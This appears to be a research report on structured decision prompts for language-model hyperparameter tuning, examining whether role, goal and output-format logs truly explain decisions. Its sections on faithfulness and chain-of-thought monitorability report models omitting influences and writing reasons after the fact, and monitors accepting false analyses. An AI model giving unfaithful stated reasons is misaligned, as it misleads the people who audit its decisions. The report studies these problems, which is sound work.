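# Structured Prompts and Readable Model Decisions: Role, Goal, Memory of Past Trials and Fixed Output Format

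## What a structured decision prompt is, and what it is said to explain

A language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text someone gives it to continue. A structured decision prompt is one that a developer uses to get a decision from the model, and it has four separate parts. The role describes the expert the model should play. The goal states what the decision should achieve. The memory of past trials lists earlier decisions and their results. The output format fixes the fields of the reply, typically the decision and a reason for it. Developers write such prompts for recurring decisions, such as how to configure a database, where to place components on a chip or which molecule to test next.

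In this report, the *record* is the text that the model returns in the fixed format, and the *stated reasons* are any grounds for the decision given in that text. A few hundred records in a row read like an engineer's notebook, and developers often present them as an explanation of how the system decides. They may be right about some systems, but reading the records cannot establish this, and "explanation" covers several claims that need different evidence.

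### The decision loop

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, write the loop in a general form. BBO stands for black-box optimisation, the search for the best input to a function whose formula nobody has and which one can only try out. After t−1 trials the history Hₜ₋₁ holds every input tried so far, paired with its result. Round t then runs

Hₜ₋₁ → xₜ → yₜ = f(xₜ) → Hₜ

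where xₜ is the new decision, f is whatever part of the world returns a result, and yₜ is that result. The pair (xₜ, yₜ) joins the history, and the loop repeats until the budget of trials runs out.

A classical optimiser computes xₜ from the history using a procedure fixed in advance. With a structured decision prompt, a program writes the history into the prompt, sends it to a language model, extracts the decision from the reply and carries it out. The program then adds the result to the history and builds the next prompt. In the simplest version, the model itself keeps nothing between calls, so trial 3 can influence trial 5 only through the prompt. Some newer systems loosen this arrangement. For example, Chen and colleagues also test agents that work in one continuous session, retrieve old results as needed and write their own analysis code before deciding.

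The standard case is hyperparameter tuning. A training procedure adjusts a very large number of values inside a machine-learning model. The *hyperparameters* are the settings of the procedure itself, which someone must choose before training starts. Two that recur in this report are the *learning rate*, which is the size of each adjustment, and the *batch size*, which is the number of examples the procedure uses before each adjustment. Training overshoots if the learning rate is too large and is slow if it is too small. To judge a choice of hyperparameters, the developer trains a model with them and measures its *validation accuracy*, the share of correct answers on examples held back from training. Each such run is a *trial*. A trial can take hours, so choosing the next one well saves time.

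The loop suits tuning because the result is a number and the allowed settings are known beforehand. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a tuner, LLMTuna, whose loop has two calls. "Suggest" gives the model the history and gets back a proposal in a fixed format, then "observe" stores the proposal with its score.

### One published prompt, part by part

In *Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning*, Naphade, Bansal and Pareek (2025) wanted small, locally run models to tune hyperparameters about as well as GPT-4. Their prompt clearly shows the parts of a structured decision prompt.

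The prompt opens by casting the model as a machine-learning expert. The same block sets the goal by naming the metric, the direction that counts as improvement and a precise target value. The prompt then describes the state of the search. One passage gives the metric's latest value, its gap to the target and its trend. Another, headed "Latest Analysis", gives a short recommendation drawn from the training logs, with an instruction to base the decision strictly on it. A further block separates the fixed hyperparameters from those the model may change, and gives a range or list of options for each of the latter. The last block requires the reply to contain a brief justification of the decision, followed by a line of machine-readable settings, such as "learning_rate=0.005".

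These blocks map onto the four parts. The persona is the role, and the metric, with its direction and target, is the goal. Performance and analysis make up the memory. The allowed ranges belong with the output format, since they limit what the fields may contain.

A separate call to a language model writes the "Latest Analysis" before the optimising call receives its prompt. After each run, an ordinary program called the Trajectory Context Summarizer compiles a report on the search so far: the trend, the latest settings, what each hyperparameter has done in the past and what changed since the previous run. The separate call reads this report, diagnoses the main problem (such as overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely to do well on new ones), selects the most important hyperparameter to change and argues for the change. It has therefore made most of the decision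 before the optimising call writes its reasoning. The published algorithm logs each round's settings, justification and training result, but the analysis goes only into the next prompt, so an auditor with only the log would see the justification without the analysis that directed the choice.

In runs of ten trials, Naphade and colleagues reached 87.00% accuracy on a set of butterfly photographs with the summariser and 69.70% without it. On house prices, the difference was under one point. They varied only the summariser, so these figures don't show whether the persona or the written reasoning improved anything.

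### A running example

The following example is invented. A developer is tuning an image classifier and wants 88% validation accuracy. Four trials have finished, and the program now sends this prompt:

```
ROLE
You are an expert in training image classifiers.

GOAL
Choose the settings for the next training run.
Metric: validation accuracy
Direction: higher is better
Target: 88%

MEMORY OF PAST TRIALS
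Trial 1: learning rate 0.1,   batch size 64, accuracy 71%
Trial 2: learning rate 0.03,  batch size 64, accuracy 78%
Trial 3: learning rate 0.01,  batch size 32, accuracy 84%
Trial 4: learning rate 0.003, batch size 32, accuracy 82%

OUTPUT FORMAT
Return one JSON object with exactly these fields:
"reason": one to three sentences giving the grounds for your choice
"learning_rate": a number from 0.0001 to 0.1
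"batch_size": one of 16, 32, 64, 128
```

JSON is a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. A plausible record, also invented, would be:

```
{
  "reason": "Accuracy rose as the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01,
             then slipped at 0.003. The best value probably lies between
             0.003 and 0.01, so I will try 0.006 with batch size 32.",
  "learning_rate": 0.006,
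  "batch_size": 32
}
```

The program would now train with these settings and add a line for trial 5 to the memory.

The reason sounds sensible, and 0.006 is a defensible choice, but the recorded explanation for the jump from 78% to 84% is the learning rate alone. The batch size also changed between trials 2 and 3, so either change, or the two together, could have caused the jump. A person skimming the log would probably miss this.

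### The claim that such logs explain the tuning

In *Large Language Model Agent for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Liu, Gao and Li (2024) made an early and strong claim that structured prompts make a model's decisions readable. In their system, AgentHPO, a Creator agent proposes hyperparameter settings, and an Executor agent runs the training and summarises the outcome. Each round adds the settings, the Creator's rationale and the outcome to a log, which the Creator reads before proposing again. At the end, the Creator writes an analysis of what each hyperparameter did.

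Liu and colleagues object to conventional automatic tuning partly because it does not show users why it picks a configuration. They write that AgentHPO provides "explainable results" and that its textual explanations foster trust. Because the log contains an explanation for each trial, they conclude directly that the tuning is explainable. Their evidence is a set of sample logs. The main text includes an excerpt, and an appendix shows the first trial, the best trial and the closing analysis for one image-classification task, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4.

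The sample log of GPT-3.5's best trial lists nine settings and gives no reason for any of them. The model's closing analysis states that larger batch sizes, "e.g., 128", performed better, although the best trial used 128 and the weaker first trial used 256. The trials in between might support the statement, but the appendix omits them. The log of GPT-4's best trial includes a comment on almost every setting and refers back to earlier experiments, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of more advanced understanding. One comment justifies a batch size of 96 as lying between two sizes already tested, but 96 is outside the search space, since the paper allows only 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 for this task.

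Liu and colleagues did not test whether the system's choice depended on the reason it gave, or whether someone reading the log could predict what the system would do. We can learn little about either from a sample log. The reasons may still be true, and users may still learn something from them.

Recent papers continue to make this claim. *LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection* (2025) counts interpretability among the advantages of language-model tuners because their structured outputs come with reasoning traces, and it supports this with selected traces. *A Meta-Knowledge-Augmented LLM Framework for Hyperparameter Optimization in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) compares traces written with and without extra background knowledge and finds that those written with it are better grounded and more transparent. *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for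 Open-World Automated Machine Learning* (2026) examines many more examples. It collects 2,500 search steps on each of two tasks and sorts the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, into six patterns. This is a useful catalogue of what the model writes, but it leaves open whether the written reasoning determines the model's choice.

### How well language models tune

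Language-model tuners have a mixed record against the alternatives, and the results seem to depend heavily on the number of trials. If they clearly performed better, developers would have reason to use them regardless of how useful their logs were.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran the comparison on *autoresearch*, a public project in which a language-model agent improves the training code of a small language model. They gave nine methods the same 24 hours of training time and repeated each run with three random seeds. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs per byte of unseen text, so lower is better, and the starting configuration scored about 0.991. Most methods searched the same 14 hyperparameters:

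| Method | Best score (mean) |
|---|---|
| TPE, a classical method that models where good and bad results fall | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES, a classical method that reshapes a cloud of candidates after each result | 0.9785 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Language model choosing settings from the trial history | 0.9904 |

The language model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, did worse than random choice. It rarely crashed the training, but it settled early into a narrow region, and its steps between trials were about a seventh the size of TPE's. Another method, LLAMBO, uses a language model to predict how settings will score. In the version that showed the model failed runs, 48% of trials still ran out of memory, against 56% for random search and 11% for TPE. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to track the state of the search. People reading the records therefore can't assume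 that a decision made good use of the history just because the prompt included it.

The language model did better when it was not limited to the fixed list of settings and could rewrite the training code. Qwen3.5 scored 0.9814 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.9770, which is close to TPE's result but still worse. The best result, 0.9739, came from Centaur, a hybrid that runs CMA-ES throughout. On 30% of trials, Centaur shows the optimiser's internal state to a language model, which can override the optimiser's proposal.

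In two other studies from 2026, however, both with far fewer trials, language models did better than classical methods. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed five new configurations on each of 30 tasks and used a scale where 0 matches the starting configuration and 1 matches the reference result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and the best classical method 0.018. The advantage was uneven across tasks, and three of the six commercial models scored −1, the lowest possible score, on the two graph-learning tasks. Chen and colleagues allowed 25 new trials after five shared ones, on 25 tuning tasks. A language model prompted directly with the history scored 0.519 and an agent with a workspace 0.554, compared with 0.432 for the best classical optimiser.

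Ferreira and colleagues' methods mostly ran for 300 trials or more. A likely explanation is that a language model can suggest settings that usually work from the start, which helps a lot in the first few trials but less once a classical optimiser has data to learn from. The models and tasks differ too, so the trial budget may not fully explain the results. For tabular data, *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) attributes the early lead to a default configuration rather than to the model.

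It also criticises Naphade and colleagues for dropping the classical baseline. They do report figures for random search and Bayesian optimisation, a classical method that fits a statistical model to past results, but they took them from the AgentHPO work instead of running either method. Four of the six figures in their Bayesian column are listed under random search in the 2024 AgentHPO paper. Their results are decent evidence for the summariser but weak evidence against classical tuning.

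### Four claims inside "interpretable"

When a developer calls a log interpretable, at least four different claims may be in play.

| Claim | The question it answers | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Can a person easily read and follow the stated reasons? | Readers try to follow the text |
| Coverage | Do the stated reasons contain all the reasoning needed to reach the decision? | Readers try to get from the text to the decision without adding steps |
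| Faithfulness | Do the stated reasons reflect what actually produced the decision? | Experimenters change the reasons, the inputs or the model's internal activity and watch the decision |
| Monitorability | Can an observer predict a property of the model's behaviour from the stated reasons? | The observer's predictions beat a baseline on new cases |

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to score the legibility and coverage of a model's reasoning, each from 0 to 4. Reasoning gets full marks for legibility if a person can follow it, even if it is wrong or confused. It gets full marks for coverage if a reader with the user's expertise could reach the same output from it without adding any non-trivial steps.

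Legibility and coverage can vary independently. When Emmons and colleagues deleted paragraphs from good chains of thought, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed perfectly readable. A complete derivation in a language the user cannot read would score 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility. GPT-3.5's best trial in the AgentHPO appendix is a real example of a record that anyone can read but that contains no reasoning. The invented record above is also fully legible, and its reasoning leads the reader to the interval between 0.003 and 0.01. It does not explain why the value should be 0.006 rather than 0.005, or why the batch size should stay at 32.

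Emmons and colleagues found scores above 95% on both measures for all five models they tested. They counted only hard questions that the models had answered correctly, because on an easy task a model may not need to write anything down, and its chain of thought may be a rationalisation composed afterwards. This result doesn't give the same assurance about tuning records, since a model can name a learning rate without first writing out a reason. Huai and colleagues required a short explanation from the models they ran locally but only the settings from the commercial models, and the highest overall scores came from the commercial group. Ferreira and colleagues' prompt for the fixed list of settings demands a JSON object with "no explanation".

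Faithfulness is therefore a separate question from legibility and coverage. Suppose the model in the running example favours 0.006 because similar values are common in the training scripts it learned from, and then writes an argument about the interval. The record would be identical to one in which that argument had led to the choice, and it would score the same on legibility and coverage, but it would be wrong about what produced the decision. Experiments have found models leaving out factors that influenced them, so this is a practical concern.

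Monitorability and faithfulness can also diverge, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show with two case studies in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In the first, a model analysed computer code for security holes. The researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with identifying a vulnerability and suppressed it. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some causal evidence, though well short of proof, that the written analysis was related to the model's computation. Three other language models then graded the analyses. They saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but graded only 42% of cases exactly right, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In one case, all three accepted a report of a buffer overflow that could not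 occur.

In the second study, by contrast, Li and colleagues gave models factual questions with and without a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly distinguished cases where the hint had changed the answer from cases where it had not. But seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unverified. A rule that used only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success may not have depended on the stated reasons at all.

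The same problem applies to monitoring tuning records. The reply contains both the reason and the settings, so "predicting" a learning rate of 0.006 from a sentence that names 0.006 shows nothing. A fair test would have the observer predict something the record does not already contain, such as whether the model will lower the learning rate again if trial 5 scores poorly. Predictions from the reasons would then have to be more accurate than predictions from the settings and scores alone. A model might pass that test even if it writes every reason after the fact, provided its rationalisations follow a regular pattern.

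## Defining the role

The role is usually the first line of a structured decision prompt, and often the shortest. In the running example, it is "You are an expert in training image classifiers." Research papers mostly call such a line a *persona*. Their personas range from a short label to a paragraph about advanced degrees and decades of experience.

Because a language model continues text, a role line makes some continuations more likely than others. This gives the developer an easy way to influence the reply's vocabulary, level of detail and viewpoint. For example, the reply will probably focus more on training time if the prompt casts the model as a budget manager, and more on accuracy if it casts the model as a researcher. The role line can also define the model's authority, such as letting it recommend a run but leaving approval to a person. This only makes the model more likely to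 stay within that limit, so if the limit matters, the program that carries out the decisions has to enforce it.

Many developers also expect the word "expert" to improve the model's decisions. The role line contains no facts about the task, and training has already fixed what the model knows. But the line might help the model use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't, so the idea is worth testing.

### Whether an expert role improves accuracy

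Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that an expert role can make a model less accurate. They tested personas of three lengths, from a label such as "You are a mathematician." to a description of about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). On MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the label and 66.3% with the long description. The models did not write answers in this test. Instead, the researchers counted whichever letter from A to D the model rated most probable as its answer. They suggest that a persona pushes a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

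That may be right, but one of their results suggests a simpler cause. On the social-science questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The persona was a general "helpful assistant", used in place of a social-science expert. A model that always picked the same letter would score about that, so the persona may have disrupted how the model chose a letter rather than its knowledge of the subject.

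Results were more favourable on MT-Bench, which has 80 open-ended questions, ten in each of eight categories. Another language model scores the replies from 1 to 10. The long personas raised scores in five categories (writing, role play, reasoning, extracting information, and science and engineering) and lowered them in maths, coding and the humanities. The largest changes were 0.65 points in either direction, and with ten questions per category, a couple of odd replies could account for much of that. The gains also depend on the model, since Mistral-7B did worse with the matching expert in all eight categories. A "safety monitor" persona produced a clearer gain in caution, raising refusals of 79 prompts designed to get round a model's safety training from 53.2% to 70.9%, as one would expect if a role mainly sets a viewpoint.

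In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reached a milder conclusion about expert personas. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks, using one-line personas such as "You are an expert in math". Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Personas that another model wrote for each question, such as "an expert in elastic collisions", produced significant average gains if they were reasonably specific. The average gain from using one expert persona for a whole task was not statistically significant.

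They also tried personas that should make no difference, consisting only of a name or a favourite colour. Performance changed significantly in 14% to 59% of tasks, mostly for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. These figures are for the worst of twelve names or six colours, so a typical name or colour does less damage. Larger models were no more robust. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only those with at least 70 billion parameters.

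The two studies are compatible. Most of the tasks in *Principled Personas* have between a few hundred and about a thousand questions, so a drop of three or four points can easily fail to reach significance. The same drop is unmistakable over the 14,042 questions in Hu and colleagues' study. The models in *Principled Personas* also generated a reply from which a program extracted the answer, so they had room to work through the question. Its best results came from a 70-billion-parameter model given a new role for every question, whereas most of Hu and colleagues' models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so I would not apply the exact figures to current models.

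*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains, of up to 44 points, from combining expert roles with step-by-step reasoning in tests of 20 models. On one set of algebra problems, Gemma3-12B scored 20.87% when asked directly, 23.23% with step-by-step reasoning and 67.32% with a role as well. But these problems have five options, so the first two scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing, even though the same model solved over 85% of a set of school maths problems. The scoring program took the first token that looked like an answer, so the role may have changed which token it picked up by changing how the replies presented the answer. On a set of commonsense questions, the same method lowered Phi4-14B's score from 73.2% to 40.0%.

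There is one small comparison for hyperparameter tuning itself. In *Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2023) ran 32 tuning tasks with and without the line "You are a machine learning expert". The language model beat random search on 29 tasks with the line and 26 without it, but its median improvement over random search was 7.75% with the line and 13.79% without it. They ran each task once, with models of the GPT-4 generation, and then kept the line for the rest of their experiments. The result gives little reason to keep or drop the line.

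### What a role does to the reasons

Giving a model a role changes its writing more reliably than its accuracy. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and a second model scored the answers from 1 to 5. With the best-matched roles, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. The answers became longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. Roles slightly improved answers to requests for advice but worsened explanations of concepts.

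*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated decisions and reasons separately. In the main experiment, three models labelled 500 social-media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and listed the words that had led to each label. Each model did this with a neutral prompt and with 21 personas, each specifying one attribute, such as an age, a religion or a political view. The researchers compared the models' labels with human annotators' labels, and the listed words with the words the annotators had marked.

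The effect on the labels depended on the model. Eleven personas significantly reduced Mistral-Medium's errors, sixteen significantly increased Qwen3-32B's, and GPT-OSS-120B changed little. Even where a persona improved the labels, it did not significantly improve how well the words the model listed as its reasons matched the annotators' choices. Several personas made the match worse. This match also tests only whether the reasons look right to people. The researchers acknowledge that the words a model lists may not be the ones that produced its label.

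They also measured the readability of the written reasoning with the Flesch reading ease score, which is based on sentence and word length and is higher for easier text. Mistral-Medium's reasoning scored 86.5 (very plain English) when its persona was a person with no formal education, and 28.3 (something like an academic article) when its persona had higher education. Yet its labels agreed closely across the education personas, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

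Changing the role sometimes changes the decision. One post joked that white South Africans manage to look corporate in their swimming costumes. GPT-OSS-120B labelled it hate speech as a person with higher education, offensive as a left-wing person or one with no formal education, and normal as a right-wing person. The annotators had labelled it hate speech. With higher education, the model discussed social context and power dynamics in its reasoning, while with no formal education it began by admitting that it hadn't had much schooling. Each explanation is a passable argument for its label, and a reader who saw only one couldn't tell that a different role line would have changed the label. The researchers picked this post to illustrate stereotyped reasoning, and the model's labels mostly agreed across personas, so such changes are not the norm.

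The expert wording an auditor finds in a log is partly a product of the role line. If a record discusses "generalisation" and "the loss landscape", the model may be using those terms because the developer asked for an expert, so they are weak evidence that the decision has better grounds.

An answer can sound expert and still be wrong, as an example from Hu and colleagues shows. Asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, Mistral-7B correctly answered 35/36 with no persona. Given a mathematician persona, it worked through the steps but counted nine outcomes that total less than 3, when there is only one. This style can also mislead a model that is grading answers. When Mistral-7B graded its own answers one at a time, its grades favoured the mathematician's version in 68 of 100 comparisons, although a separate judge's maths scores fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with that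 persona.

People may have similar trouble. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants read a model's explanation and then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question. Their comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion the model then applied, and could distract when they were persuasive but uninformative about the next answer.

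### Where persona words act in the network

A persona can also affect an answer when the model writes no reasons. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) changed one word in the role, for example from "good student" to "Asian student", and traced the effect through the network. Their main model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, answered MMLU questions with a single letter.

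*Activation patching* means copying part of a network's internal activity from one run into another. Poonia and Jain took questions that the model answered correctly with one persona and wrongly with another. They ran the second prompt again, but replaced the output of one component with its output from the first run. If this moved the model towards the correct answer, that component, or something later that depends on it, had carried the influence of the persona. Their measure was

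Δ = [ℓ(correct, patched) − ℓ(correct, unpatched)] − [mean ℓ(patched) − mean ℓ(unpatched)]

where ℓ is the raw score the network gives an answer letter, and the means are over all four letters. Subtracting the change in the mean removes any shift that raises or lowers all four equally.

Two groups of components stood out across all ten pairs of personas: the early multi-layer perceptron layers (1 to 3), which process each token separately, and attention layers in the middle of the network (9 to 11), which move information between tokens. Patching the first perceptron layer at the persona word alone had nearly the same effect as patching it everywhere. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers turn the persona word into a richer representation, which the middle layers then use in choosing the answer.

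The models were very small, and on average they gave the correct answer a probability only 0.27 percentage points lower with negative personas than with positive ones. The patching also used only questions where the persona had flipped the answer. Still, the experiment shows that a role word can affect a model's decision without going through any written argument. A record of the decision can therefore leave out the role's influence entirely, so the tests for omitted influences in a later section are needed.

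### The role-swap test

A developer can test what a role line does in a particular system by running the same case with the role removed or swapped and the rest of the prompt unchanged. The decisions and the reasons need to be compared separately, because either can change without the other.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, did something similar with fiction. Six models played the characters in 40 stories. At each of 3,846 decision points, the researchers removed the character's persona, kept its name, location and factual memories, and had the model choose again. A judge model placed both actions on a five-step scale, with giving way at one end and crossing a line at the other. The personas were easy to recognise in interviews with the characters, with average grades between 87 and 96 out of 100. Yet they changed the outcome at fewer than one decision point in five, and a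 character's interview grade did not predict how far its persona moved its choices. We can infer little about tuning from that proportion, but a role can evidently be obvious in the text and still have little effect on what the model does.

Other prompt changes can cause the same split. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for planning experiments, explicit four-step instructions raised nine models' scores for reasoning about predictions. Their accuracy changed by −5.5 to +4.5 points, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

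One reply per role is not enough, because the same prompt can produce different decisions. Naphade and colleagues asked several models ten times each for the best learning rate, with an identical prompt, and the smaller models' answers were widely scattered. So the test needs repeated runs, say 20 with each role line, at the sampling settings the real system uses. The question is whether replies differ more between roles than they do within one role. For learning rates, a suitable distance between two values is d(x, y) = |log₁₀ x − log₁₀ y|, which treats a doubling as the same size of change anywhere in the range. The difference between roles A and B is then

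D = 2 × mean d(A, B) − mean d(A, A) − mean d(B, B)

where each mean is over pairs of different replies. If the role has no effect, D will be close to zero. To see how large a D chance alone would produce, the developer can shuffle the role labels among the replies many times and recompute it. For batch size, counting how often each value occurs is enough.

Comparing the reasons requires reading them. Word counts and reading-ease scores capture style, but the more important differences are in which trials each reason mentions, which settings it links to good or bad results, and whether its claims about the memory are true. Hiding the role line from the readers helps.

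| Decisions | Grounds cited | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The role affects wording at most |
| Same | Different | The role shapes the explanation; the grounds may not be what drives the choice |
| Different | Different | The role influences the decision, and its text belongs in any explanation |
| Different | Same | The record omits whatever changed the decision |

For the tuning prompt in the running example, the developer would keep the four trials, the goal and the output format, and change only the role. Suppose that 20 runs with each version gave these invented results:

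| Role line | Median learning rate | Replies choosing batch size 32 | Reasons noting that batch size also changed between trials 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an expert in training image classifiers." | 0.006 | 19 | 1 |
| None | 0.006 | 18 | 2 |
| "You manage the computing budget for a research team." | 0.006 | 7 | 1 |

The expert line makes no visible difference to the settings here. If its reasons use "the optimal region" in place of "the best value so far", only the wording differs. The budget manager role does change the batch size, probably because larger batches often make training faster. Where the reasons given under that role mention speed, they at least reflect the new viewpoint, but where they still cite only accuracy, the auditor has found an influence that the record leaves out. Under all three roles, nearly every reply overlooks the change in batch size between trials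 2 and 3.

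## Stating the goal

The goal is more useful to an auditor than the role line. It defines what counts as a good decision, so the auditor can check both the model's decision and its stated reasons against it. The role line offers little to check against, because no learning rate is plainly right or wrong for "an expert in training image classifiers".

### The parts of a goal statement

The goal in the running example has a metric, a direction and a target. A usable goal statement also needs the constraints, the remaining budget and a stopping rule. With those added, the block might read:

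```
GOAL
Choose the settings for the next training run.
Metric: validation accuracy on the 5,000 held-back images
Direction: higher is better
Target: 88%
Constraints: each run must finish within 2 hours
Budget: 6 of 10 runs left
Stopping rule: stop when the same settings reach 88% with two
               different random seeds, or when no runs are left
```

Each line gives the reader grounds to object to reasons that would otherwise sound fine. The reasons in this table are invented:

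| Part | A plausible reason | The reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | "Error on the training examples was still falling in trial 4." | That is not the metric, and accuracy on new images may have stopped rising |
| Direction | "Trial 4 improved on trial 3." | Accuracy fell from 84% to 82% |
| Target | "We are nearly there, so small adjustments will do." | The best trial is four points short |
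| Constraints | "Batch size 16 often gives better accuracy." | Small batches usually train more slowly, and the run has only two hours |
| Budget | "This run will explore the top of the range." | Reasonable with six runs left, but hard to defend with one |
| Stopping rule | "Further tuning is unlikely to help." | Six runs remain and none has reached 88% |

The record from the running example also looks weaker against the fuller goal. A learning rate of 0.006 might gain a point over trial 3, but the target is four points away, and the recorded reason doesn't explain why a small refinement is the best use of one of the six runs.

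If the goal were only "improve the model", one record could list faster training as the reason for a larger batch size. The next could list a possible gain in accuracy as the reason for a smaller one, and a third could list stability as the reason for a lower learning rate. Speed, accuracy and stability are all improvements, so the reader would have no grounds for objecting when the aim changed from one record to the next.

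Naming the metric may not be enough if the model misunderstands the name. In *LLMZero* (2026), a system that tunes reinforcement learning for language models, even recent models confused a limit on how far training may change a model's behaviour with a limit on the length of its replies, because engineers call both "clipping". The prompt therefore describes twelve metrics.

The direction line, "higher is better", ranks the results but doesn't tell the model which way to move the settings. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with coffee. "Too hot" tells the person making it to lower the temperature, while "the temperature is not quite right" doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower it. The paper found language models especially good at optimising when they received directional feedback. A tuner usually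 gets only a score, so it has to infer from past trials which way to move. A reader should look for this inference in the stated reasons.

The stopping rule in the example requires two random seeds (numbers that fix the random parts of a run) because accuracy varies by chance between runs with identical settings. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a language-model agent proposes and runs experiments until a stopping condition is met. A separate check then measures how much results vary between seeds and retrains the best configuration with new seeds to see whether its gain exceeds that variation by a fixed margin. Without such a check, the search could end after a lucky run, and anyone reading the record could wrongly attribute the result to the settings.

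Naphade and colleagues do not list the number of runs left among the parts of their prompt, although each search had only ten. They do have the analysing model forecast the improvement it expects from its recommendation. This is a good addition because the forecast can be checked against the next result.

### The car wash experiment

A goal statement can also affect the decision if the model has to write the goal before choosing. The clearest demonstration is a small experiment by Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user wanted to wash a car and that the car wash was 100 metres away, and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be at the car wash. Several well-known models had recommended walking.

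Jo had noticed that InterviewMate, an interview-coaching system whose prompt has several layers, got the question right, and wanted to know which layer was responsible. One layer was STAR, a template from job-interview preparation that makes the model write out the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order. Jo ran six versions of the prompt 20 times each:

| Prompt | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
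| Question only | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Expert adviser role | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Role and user profile (including the car's model and that it was parked in the driveway) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| All of these plus simulated retrieved notes | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The role made the replies slower but never changed the answer, which fits the weak evidence for expert roles in general. The profile contained the fact the model needed, yet it helped much less than a template that added no new facts.

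Jo's explanation centres on the Task line. Without the template, the model can go straight from "100 metres" to "a short walk", but the template makes it first write what the user is trying to achieve. If it writes that the task is to get the car to the car wash, the unstated requirement becomes part of the text it is continuing, and "drive" follows easily, but if it writes about getting the person there, walking still looks sensible. In the role-and-STAR condition, the Task line was mainly about the car in all 17 correct replies and mainly about the person in all three wrong ones.

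Jo observed the Task lines but did not alter them, so something earlier in the model's processing might have produced both the car-centred line and the right answer. A stronger test would insert each version of the line into the reply and let the model continue. Jo also did not include a plain instruction to reason step by step, so some of the gain may come from writing more before answering rather than from stating the goal.

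The difference between 0 and 17 correct answers out of 20 is far too large to be chance, but the smaller gains could be. Jo credits the profile with 10 percentage points on top of STAR and the retrieved notes with another 5, which are gains of two correct answers and one. Even the difference between 17 and 20 would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.23 by Fisher's exact test), and 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 64% to 95%.

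When the model answered wrongly, Jo also asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model then corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases where the original prompt was the bare question, in two of three where it included role and STAR, and not in the one case where it also included the profile. Jo suggests that a structured argument for the wrong answer makes that answer harder to abandon, which is plausible but based on only four failures with the structured prompts.

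This evidence comes from one question, one model and one author, who was studying the prompt design of a system already in use. It would be rash to expect a similar gain in tuning, where the prompt usually states the requirements already. But a line such as "Task: gain four points on the best run, with six runs left" is short and gives the reader something to check. It can only influence the decision if it comes before it. Jo's second experiment, on instructions to answer first, is better discussed with the order of the output fields.

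### What models pursue when nobody sets the goal

If the prompt leaves the goal open, the model's behaviour will still favour some outcomes over others. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an alchemy game. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions and tries to guess its recipe, an ordered sequence of two or four ingredients. The instructions explain the rules but set no objective. The player takes 12 practice turns, then 144 turns with a free choice of potion, followed by a surprise test on all the recipes.

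The researchers compared 175 people with five models, running each model 50 times. Every prompt contained the results of earlier turns, much as a tuning prompt does. These are averages for the people and three of the models:

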